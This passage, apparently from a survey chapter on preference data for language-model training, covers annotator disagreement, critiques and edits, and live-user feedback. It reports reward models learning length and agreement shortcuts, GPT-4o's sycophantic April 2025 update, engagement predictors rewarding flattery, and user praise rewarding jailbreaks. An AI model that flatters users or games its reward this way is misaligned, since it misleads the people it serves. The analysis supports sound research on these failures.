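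Using the low score works because a harmful answer may be excellent by one criterion and terrible by the other. Suppose its scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while those of a safe refusal have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher average, but its first percentile is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal. This method would also penalize any other divisive response, including the Pell Grant advice.

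*Diverging Preferences* also tested reward models that predict a spread. On MultiPref, the best one was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model at picking the preferred response (66%). Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, it identified the disputed one 61.5% of the time, compared with less than 50% for every ordinary reward model tested. This model could help a developer find pairs to inspect, but it isn't accurate enough to rely on alone.

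### Asking people to predict other people's votes

Suppose 40% of annotators check the meeting note and pick B, while 60% don't check and pick C. The annotators who checked know that many people won't, so they predict that 40% will pick B. The others see no reason to pick B and predict 5%. The average prediction is 19%, but B gets 40%. The *surprisingly popular* method chooses B because it got more votes than people predicted, even though C won the vote.

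*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) tested a version of this method for rankings. The researchers asked 1,152 people to rank countries by population, films by box-office earnings or paintings by auction price and, in most formats, to predict how others would answer. They then combined many rankings of five items into one ranking of 36 items. When people gave full rankings and full predictions, the best of three ordinary voting rules produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.40 with the true order. Adding the predictions raised the correlation to 0.86.

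These questions have known answers, and nobody in the study judged model responses. The method could help when a minority notices a factual error that most people miss. It has no clear use when people want different things, because a preference, such as one for brevity, isn't correct just because it is more common than expected.

### When one standard is the better choice

A developer usually has to release one model with one default way of answering, so someone has to settle the disagreements. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) accept that a single combined judgement can be useful when a system must choose one action. They also warn that dividing people into smaller and smaller groups leaves few judgements per group and can lead a developer to mistake noise or a stereotype for a real difference.

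People also agree about many things. Participants in PRISM rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, and their answers varied fairly little. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at only 54 on average, and those answers varied widely. Whether a deadline is right doesn't depend on personal standards, and pooling many judgements is a good way to remove random errors about it.

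Developers may also not want to serve some preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving more weight to strong feelings would help the students who need Pell Grants, but catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Kirk and colleagues add that some people's preferences conflict with their own interests or with other people's.

A model can match the average preference across a population and still be wrong about every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one in which 80% prefer an option and one in which 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall average of 50% but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

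The case for one standard is therefore strongest for facts and explicit instructions, and weakest for length, tone and contested values, where a model could follow the user's wishes or ask about them. A developer can decide which disagreements need one standard after collecting the data if it keeps the individual judgements with annotator codes. These can be averaged or turned into a majority vote later, but they can't be recovered if only the majority vote was kept. Keeping them creates a privacy risk, especially when the records include personal details and conversations about sensitive subjects.

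## What a label leaves unsaid about reasons, and what marks, critiques and edits add

An annotator code shows who preferred summary B to summary C, but not why. The annotator may have chosen B because it gave the right deadline, because its prose was plainer or because of a single phrase, and the record would be the same in each case.

Suppose a reward model scores a summary by adding one weight if the deadline is right and another if the prose is plain. B gets both weights and C gets neither, so the Bradley-Terry probability that B is preferred to C depends only on the sum of the weights. The reward models in the table all fit the label equally well, but they give different scores to E, which is C with the deadline corrected.

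| Weight for a right deadline | Weight for plain prose | Chance that B beats C | Chance that E beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 12% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

The last reward model would train a language model to write flat prose and ignore dates, even if a thousand more people made the same comparison.

### Shortcuts in length, agreement and tone

A network can detect plain prose from the summary alone, but it has to compare the summary with the note to check a date. When an easy feature and a hard one both fit the labels, the network may learn to rely on the easy one.

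Length is the clearest case. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on three datasets in which the preferred response was only somewhat more likely to be the longer one. It then measured how closely each model's scores followed length among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Preferred response is the longer one | Correlation of length with reward | Reward gain left at equal length |
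|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human choices between answers) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD (dialogue pairs made by a model) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

The last column comes from training a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, the model's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its reward rose. But when the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, almost all of the increase in reward disappeared.

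Singhal and colleagues also replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on human choices. Length alone doesn't explain this result, because the judges preferred the longest of eight samples from the original model only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model prevented padding and led to more descriptive answers.

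The researchers tracked individual training pairs to see how a slight imbalance toward longer responses led to such a strong preference for length. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs and high confidence mainly on those where the longer response had won. Their confident errors nearly always favored the longer response. Removing pairs until neither length had an advantage lowered the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing. The best result was on Stack, where training on balanced data produced shorter answers that the AI judges preferred to those from ordinary training 57% of the time.

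In the 2026 comparison of written and spoken responses, Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated longer responses higher in both forms. NVIDIA tries to counter this preference in its guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference by telling annotators to choose the shorter response when two are otherwise tied.

Another possible shortcut is agreement with the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a false claim because the user believes it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

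$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $a$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $b$ has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ shows how much the feature counts when the others are held fixed. This formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The data rewarded truthfulness as well, though, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

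A feature called "matches the user's beliefs" can't distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by using an AI grader to judge whether each claim a user made was valid and how far each response supported it, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more supportive response was preferred than the less supportive one.

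| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by site visitors) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both responses were equally supportive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is a large exception.

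A weak preference in the data can become a strong one in the reward model. The 10.6-point gap in HH-RLHF is close to the advantage that longer answers had in WebGPT (55.7% against 44.3%), which was enough to make length dominate the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the data, not reward models trained on it, so agreement may not behave the same way. But they warn that in a dataset full of valid claims, labels could favor agreement for the right reason and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded.

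Tone is harder to correct for, because it can stop annotators from noticing a fault at all. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers scored the responses from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each contained particular types of error. The researchers checked 300 examples of each type themselves.

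The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They thought cautious responses had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' own checks found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall score at 0.68, although some of that may be because good answers sound confident. If C states its wrong deadline confidently, an annotator may never check the note.

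NVIDIA later examined the reasons annotators gave for their preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference. According to an AI classifier, only 0.3% of the justifications mentioned how authoritative a response was, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or a match with the user's style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. That may be right, but annotators can't report an influence they didn't notice. Someone who trusted C because of its tone would probably write that C was accurate.

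### Marking the faulty words

The smallest addition to a label is a mark on the part of the response that led the annotator to choose it. An annotator reading C highlights the date and chooses "factual error" from a list. For A, they might highlight the last two sentences and choose "unnecessary".

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) turned such marks into rewards in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault, and most of these gave a score after each sentence or part of a sentence instead of one score at the end. If $r_k(s)$ is the score for fault type $k$ on segment $s$ and $w_k$ is the weight a developer gives that fault, the total is

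$$R=\sum_k w_k\sum_s r_k(s)$$

In C, the sentence with the deadline would lose points for accuracy while the other two would not. Training can then make that sentence less likely without also making the good prose around it less likely. With a single score for the whole summary, training needs many examples of the wrong date surrounded by different text to achieve the same effect.

But marks don't remove the annotator's biases. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no less accurate than usual, and the instructions said to judge facts without regard to the request. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in them. People seem to find more kinds of fault in a response once they decide it is bad.

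### Critiques that guide a revision

A mark shows where the fault is, and a critique can also include the correction, such as "The deadline should be Thursday, not Tuesday." A reward model can't take that sentence as a label, but a language model can read it and act on it.

Scheurer and colleagues (2023) use critiques for training in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. A person writes a critique of a response, and the model receives the prompt, the response and the critique and writes a revision. The developer keeps revisions that improve on the original, then trains the model to produce them from the prompt alone. For C, the person would write a sentence of critique and the model would revise the response into something like E.

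Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested whether critiques add anything to a numerical reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on puzzles, mathematics and stories. After each first attempt, a much larger Qwen model wrote a critique, and the Llama model tried again. At test time, the Llama model got no critique and only one attempt.

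In their first method, the model learns to give its revised answer straight away. Each revised answer $y_1$ receives the credit

$$A = R(y_1)-\bar{R}_0$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one first attempt in ten is correct. A correct revision then gets a credit of 0.9 and a wrong one −0.1, so failed revisions also teach the model something. Training only on successful revisions, as in Scheurer and colleagues' method, has no such penalty, and it did worse in these experiments.

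The choice of baseline matters a good deal. The usual practice would be to compare each revision with the average of its group. If critiques work so well that 95% of revisions are correct, all eight revisions in a group will be correct 66% of the time. Each revision then equals the average and gets zero credit, so the model learns nothing from the critique that helped it.

The second method trains the model to predict the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. When a model almost never solves a puzzle, the reward is nearly always zero and provides little information, but the model can still learn from the critique of each failed attempt.

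| Test, one attempt and no critique | Reward only | Learning revised answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 competition problems | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench stories (out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques helped, beyond giving the model a second attempt. They replaced each critique with a sentence indicating only whether the model's answer was correct. Learning from revised answers then worked less well on the puzzles and the mathematics.

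This is good evidence that text can carry more information than a score, but weaker evidence about critiques from people. The Qwen model had 235 billion parameters, so its critiques probably passed on some of its ability to solve the problems. Reinforcement learning also needs a critique of every new attempt, which a model can supply but a developer couldn't pay people to write.

### Editing the response

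An annotator can edit a response without explaining what was wrong with it. Correcting the deadline in C produces E, which a developer can use both as a text to imitate in supervised fine-tuning and as the preferred response in a comparison with C.

Because only the date differs, this comparison forces the reward model to put weight on the deadline. DPO also benefits. The words before the date are identical in both texts and have the same probability, so they cancel, and training acts on the date and what comes after it. (The Bradley-Terry model may not fit such pairs, as Pukdee and colleagues point out.)

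NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collects both critiques and edits, and is a companion to the comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. More than 7,000 annotators took part. Three to five of them critiqued each response in 50 to 250 words, using a fixed opening phrase to rate it from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. NVIDIA kept the three critiques whose opening phrases agreed most and passed them to a different group, who edited the response and summarised their changes. It didn't ask for edits to responses that most annotators called perfect, which had nothing to fix, or to useless ones, which needed a complete rewrite.

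At first many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they disliked. These edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting is easier than writing. NVIDIA had the edits redone and kept the bad ones as the losing responses in comparisons, with the corrected edits as the winners.

From this material NVIDIA trained one model to write critiques and another to edit. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave a poor editor, which returned about 30% of responses unchanged. This happened because fine-tuning scores the model word by word. If C has 60 words and a person changes one, a model that copies C gets 59 words right. NVIDIA then trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit beat either a bad edit or no edit, and reinforcement learning with that reward model stopped the copying.

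The two models raised the Arena Hard score of Llama 3.3 from 62.4 to 74.8, and of NVIDIA's stronger Llama model from 85.0 to 87.0. Wang and colleagues tested what the critiques contributed by training another editor on the same edits without the critiques. They compared it with an editor that had been trained with critiques but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

| Test | No editing | Editing without critiques | Editing with critiques |
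|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (easy prompts) | 57.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 |
| MT-Bench (medium) | 8.98 | 9.14 | 9.12 |
| Arena Hard (hard) | 85.0 | 84.5 | 86.4 |

Critiques did not help on easy prompts. They may help on hard ones, where an editor needs to know what is wrong before fixing it, but the margins of error on Arena Hard overlap. All these tests used AI judges. In a small human check, eight annotators compared responses written with and without a version of the system that generated many drafts and critiques. The check covered 50 prompts, with three annotators for each. Of the 44 usable results, 16 favoured the edited response, 7 favoured the original, and 21 were about even.

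NVIDIA also trained models on the edited responses to write well on the first attempt. Llama 3.3 rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, but this gain overstates the value of editing because the drafts came from a stronger model, which scored 85.0 before any editing. Llama 3.3 could have gained most of those points by imitating the drafts. The stronger model rose 3.4 points, to 88.4.

Users also edit responses for their own purposes, without anyone paying them to. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) proposed learning from these edits in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. A language model compares its draft with the user's edited version and describes a preference that would explain the change, such as "short sentences, no greeting". When a similar task comes up, the model adds that description to the prompt. They measure success by how much the user still has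 to change.

In the experiments, GPT-4 played users with preferences the researchers had assigned, so its edits reflected those preferences more clearly than real users' edits would. Edits are more specific than labels, but the reason for an edit still has to be inferred. Someone who changes Tuesday to Thursday in a real summary may be correcting the model, or the meeting may have moved.

### Where extra detail made models worse

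Asking annotators to explain their labels in writing made results worse in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, even though a label alone can fit several explanations.

Each annotator had justified their choice in about four sentences. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to read two responses, write a justification like a person's, and then pick the better response. They trained another model to pick the better response without writing a justification.

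| What the model learned to write | RewardBench | Chat-Hard questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Up to three justifications per pair, then the winner | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| One justification per pair, then the winner | 86.1 | 71.7 | 87.2 |

NVIDIA suggests that the model can infer the reasons more effectively than it can learn them from people's explanations. Some of the explanations also gave little reasoning. Annotators had little guidance on what to write, and only about half of the explanations contained the word "because". The dataset was also small, at around 6,600 pairs, and NVIDIA cautions that more structured explanations might lead to a different conclusion.

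Justifications lowered the overall score, mostly because of mathematics and code, but they slightly improved the score on Chat-Hard. That category tests whether a model can tell a great answer from a good one in general conversation, the skill the dataset was meant to teach. NVIDIA's later judge models also write out their reasons, but the company trained them to reach the recorded verdict, so they can find reasons that work better than a person's.

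*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with images. The study used about 5,000 pictures that models had generated from text, each rated for satisfaction by nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 qualities, such as whether the picture was distorted or showed the right objects, then combined them into one score. The direct model predicted people's ratings better.

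An AI model had scored the separate qualities, so the scores may not have matched people's judgments. When human annotators compared pictures that two of the reward models had picked, they were unsure which was more captivating 62.5% of the time and which was funnier 98.6% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule based on three qualities. A reward model that learned those three did better than one trained on the final verdict. Adding more qualities made little difference, and a model given only the wrong qualities did much worse. Detailed feedback can therefore help if a developer already knows which details matter to people, but that is usually part of what the developer is trying to learn.

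### Time, agreement and gain

Detailed feedback also has to be useful enough to justify the time it takes. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of checking a one-sentence description of a short video. Participants answered yes or no, selected the wrong words, replaced the wrong words, or wrote whatever they liked. Each of the 136 people in the analysis used one method for up to 100 clips in 30 minutes.

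Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing freely took longest, with no clear difference between them. Free text had the highest overall quality score, but the scoring favoured it, because people could earn extra points by adding correct details, while a yes or no answer could earn at most one point. The quality of free text also fell sharply during the session, while that of the more structured methods fell less. By the last quarter, people were writing faster, and their free text scored below both selected and replaced words.

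The researchers then trained two video models on each kind of feedback and tested whether they could spot inaccurate descriptions.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Most of the gain came from the cheapest method, and having people select the words that were wrong added no further gain. The test used only ten clips, so these figures are uncertain. The prompts also included the person's feedback next to the description, so the models may have learned to read feedback more than to check videos.

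Shahriari and colleagues also had a language model turn the simpler kinds of feedback into full sentences, so that people didn't have to write them. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% when people had replaced the incorrect words. With yes-or-no feedback, accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, because the language model was told that something was wrong but not what, and made up an answer.

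For text responses, typing a justification costs roughly as much as four or five more judgements. Bansal and colleagues paid $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 6,000 ratings and comparisons, so each judgement took about 33 seconds if all the money went on wages. A HelpSteer2-Preference justification runs to about 100 words, which takes two and a half minutes to type at 40 words a minute, not counting time for thought. For images, Collins and colleagues found that an overall choice took 53 seconds on average, while separate choices on eight qualities took 186 seconds in total.

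The next table shows the formats side by side. The studies used different tasks and tests, so the gains are comparable only within a row. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| What the person does | Time | Agreement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates or compares responses | About 33 seconds | One person matched a panel 62.7% of the time | Baseline |
| Selects wrong words | Longer than yes or no | — | 0 and −8 points against yes or no |
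| Replaces wrong words | Longer than selecting | — | +4 and +3 points against yes or no |
| Writes a free correction | About the same as replacing | — | +10 and +10 points against yes or no |
| Justifies a preference | At least 2.5 minutes of typing | κ of 0.489 on the preference, before filtering | −1.9 points against the winner only |
| Critiques a response for an editor | 50 to 250 words of writing | — | +1.9 points on hard prompts, −3.0 on easy ones, against editing alone |

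Agreement on written feedback is hard to measure because two people can describe the same fault in different words, or notice different faults that are both real. NVIDIA compared its HelpSteer3 critiques only by their opening phrases. Agreement varies even on simple questions about errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reached 0.94 on whether a response refused the request, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes much more work to check.

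A developer can use different formats for different outputs. An editor can correct C's single fault in seconds, which produces a better summary and a pair that differs only in the deadline. D is vague throughout, so an editor would have to start again from the note, and a thumbs down takes far less work.

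## Votes, clicks and follow-up messages from people using a live product

Once a model is in a product, the developer can collect judgements from people using it while they work. Some press thumbs up or down, some vote between two responses, and some write back "no, shorter". An annotator is paid to judge summary D and has no other use for it, but a user who pastes in the same meeting note may have missed the meeting and need to know what to do by when.

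Users know what they need the summary for, while annotators have to guess, but users aren't always better judges. A user who attended the meeting will probably spot the wrong deadline in C, but one who missed it relies on the summary for that information. That user may give C a thumbs up, forward it to the team and discover the mistake a week later, and the thumbs up will stay in the data.

Users also choose whether and when to vote, and usually only a small share of them do. If a share $s$ of users are satisfied with a response, and satisfied and dissatisfied users vote with probabilities $v_+$ and $v_-$, the expected votes are in the ratio

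$$\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{v_+}{v_-}$$

Suppose a response satisfies 60% of users, but satisfied users vote 1% of the time and dissatisfied users vote 3% of the time. Only a third of the votes will be thumbs up, and collecting more votes won't change that. A developer could still rank responses correctly if the ratio of these two voting rates were the same for every response. But if satisfied users vote three times as often as dissatisfied ones on another kind of task, a response that satisfies only 40% of users there will get 67% thumbs up and look much better than the first one.

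### Side-by-side votes on compar:IA

The French government runs compar:IA, a public website where people compare chatbots. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe how a visitor ticks a box to allow reuse of the data and types any prompt. Two unnamed models respond side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to single messages or vote for one model overall. The site then names the models and shows roughly how much energy they used.

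Hiding the models' names prevents their reputations from influencing the vote. Visitors are unpaid, but between October 2024 and February 2026 they wrote more than 600,000 prompts and cast more than 250,000 votes. The number of votes is about the same as the number of comparisons in Community Alignment. About 89% of the data is in French, a language with little open preference data. One vote covers a whole conversation, which may contain several prompts, so these totals don't show what share of visitors voted.

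The site asks for no account and collects no demographic information. This makes it easy to take part, but nobody can check whether the voters are representative of French speakers, or reweight the votes if they aren't. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and nearly a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education. Termignon and colleagues also warn that visitors may write short prompts to test the models rather than to get something done. Since the site may publish any prompt, few people will paste in a confidential meeting note. Many votes may therefore come from people who don't need the answer, and that need is what makes a user's judgement valuable.

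Side-by-side votes share the weaknesses of other comparisons, such as a tendency to favour longer and more confident responses. They also may not reflect factual completeness, safety or long-term usefulness, and some visitors may favour whichever model responds faster. Developers can't train on everything the site publishes, because the terms for responses from proprietary models and some open-weight ones allow only analysis and evaluation.

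### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward when training an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

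OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so their feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and doesn't claim that the votes alone caused the problem.

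A small calculation shows how an added reward can do this. Suppose the primary reward puts an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward based on votes puts the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, although neither reward has changed its scores. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI gives no weights.)

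OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they could easily share the flaw in the training signal. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to follow the users' positive signals. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

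In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier that week, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That addresses the timing of the votes, but someone can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time if nothing reveals that it was bad.

### Good at tracking quality, bad as a target

Meta reached a similar conclusion about votes while building chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, each trained partly on conversations with earlier ones. Meta aimed to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters.

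Meta trained its main reward model on comparisons made by trained annotators. It also trained smaller models to predict what a user would do after a response, such as continue the chat within ten minutes, react with a heart or give a thumbs up. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs up correlated highly with the main reward model's scores. These predictions also gave similar win rates between versions and rose from version 7 to version 12.

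Nie and colleagues still found these predictors unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

- **Late votes.** Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs up to the concrete answer that follows it. The predictor therefore learns to favour long answers over questions, even if the question was what made the answer good.
- **Flattery at the end.** People tend to vote as a conversation ends, when the model is saying things like "thank you" and "have a good night". The predictor gives these pleasantries credit for the whole conversation.
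- **Uneven vote ratios.** The balance of positive and negative votes differs widely between uses such as romantic role play and image generation. A predictor can do well by recognising the use, without learning which responses are good.
- **Mood from earlier turns.** A user who is already happy is more likely to react well to the next message. The predictor gives too much weight to this mood and too little to the message it is supposed to score.

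A biased predictor can track quality quite well across models that weren't trained to maximise its score, but stop tracking it once a model is. Suppose users give a thumbs up both to helpful answers and to warm goodbyes. If two versions of a chatbot say goodbye equally often, the more helpful one will get the higher predicted score. Reinforcement learning can then raise the score by teaching the chatbot to add a warm goodbye to every message, which is easier than making it more helpful.

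Meta predicted whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, and used these predictions only to help choose the best of several responses for supervised fine-tuning. This limits the harm the predictions can do, because the choice is limited to responses a model already writes.

Annotators' comparisons had the same problem. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 higher than the old version 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released version 12 to some users, the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

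Live traffic was a useful source of prompts. Meta trained the same model once on prompts from conversations with its latest version and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The recent prompts raised engagement by 10.6% relative to the old ones. But people may talk longer to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them, and engagement measures don't separate the two.

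### Clicks

A click takes even less effort than a vote, and it usually comes before the person has seen the result. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, studied such clicks in Alibaba's Qwen App, which suggests three further edits after it creates an image and records which one the user clicks.

People are more likely to click what they see first, so treating every unclicked suggestion as worse than the clicked one would build position bias into a reward model's training data. The researchers paired each clicked suggestion only with unclicked ones above it, which the user had probably seen. A click on the third suggestion can give two pairs, and a click on the top one gives none. This reduces position bias but doesn't remove it. The method yielded 173,071 pairs for a Bradley-Terry reward model.

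Training on the clicks, along with rewards for format, length and variety, produced suggestions that experts rated more highly. But the share that didn't fit the image rose from 3.0% to 3.7%. Some were for changes to objects that weren't there, or for things the image already showed. People can be tempted to click a suggestion that the app can't carry out. The researchers then added a separate AI check of each suggestion against the image, which cut the share to 0.9%.

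### Voting after trying the result

One way to reduce this problem is to collect the judgement after people have used the output. On Code Arena, people ask for a website, receive one from each of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 of these votes, keeping only those from people who had spent one to ten minutes using the sites. They also removed ties, websites that failed to build and pairs with nearly identical code.

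The researchers then tested how well AI judges could predict the votes. Given only the code, Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of them. Adding a screenshot of each site raised this to 67.6%, and adding a record of an AI agent clicking through the sites raised it to 69.1%. A reward model trained on earlier votes improved from 68.2% to 70.2% when given such records. Another AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not clearly improve. These results suggest that the votes reflect some things people learn only by using a site, such as whether its buttons work. But the study doesn't compare votes cast before and after use, so it can't show how many people changed their minds.

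A second dataset in the same study uses complaints users made after trying a game. For example, if a user wrote that the player fell through platforms, the researchers recorded a requirement that the player must be able to stand on them and marked it as broken in that version. They marked it as working in a later version if the user confirmed the fix or stopped mentioning the problem. An AI model did the first labelling and a person checked it. The resulting dataset has 323 requirements marked as broken and 89 marked as working. Unlike a vote for one game over another, each label identifies a specific fault.

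Within ten minutes, a user can find a broken button, but not whether customers can use the site or whether a summary led someone to miss a deadline. The developer would have to ask the user again once the result was known. Many people wouldn't reply, and those with a bad outcome might be more likely to, so the replies, like votes, could misrepresent users as a whole. The delay would also slow training, and the outcome might depend on much besides the response.

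### Finding feedback in follow-up messages

Far more users write another message than praise a response. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
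| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Of the messages that weren't first requests, about 36% contained feedback on an earlier attempt and under 2% contained praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were further attempts with feedback, probably because people who got what they wanted had stopped or moved on.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined how well a model can detect this feedback. They sorted it into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying that something is wrong, saying how to fix it, and asking for missing information. Two of the researchers labelled the same set of about 54 conversations. They agreed fairly well on whether a message was feedback (κ of 0.70), but less well on its exact type (0.60).

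GPT-4o-mini did much worse. When it labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 61% of the messages it flagged were really feedback. Today's models would probably do better, but some messages are hard for anyone to classify. "Make it two sentences" is a complaint if the user always wanted two sentences, but a new request if they have just learned how little space they have. The amount of feedback counted also depends on how it is defined. In their sample of 34 WildChat conversations, Liu and colleagues counted feedback in about nine out of ten follow-up messages, far more than Jin and colleagues did.

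In both WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, prompts that led users to praise the model were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model for answering an improper request that it could have refused. In LMSYS, some used praise to encourage the model to go further. A developer who rewarded all praise would therefore reward some successful jailbreaks.

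### Turning complaints into training data

A model can use a user's complaint, such as "no, shorter", to revise a response, as it can with an annotator's critique. The developer can then train on the revision.

Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the original conversations. For each training set, they had it write new responses to 20,000 prompts, either from the prompt alone or from the prompt and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these responses. The table shows scores after training on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short conversations, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests. Higher scores are better on both.

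| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
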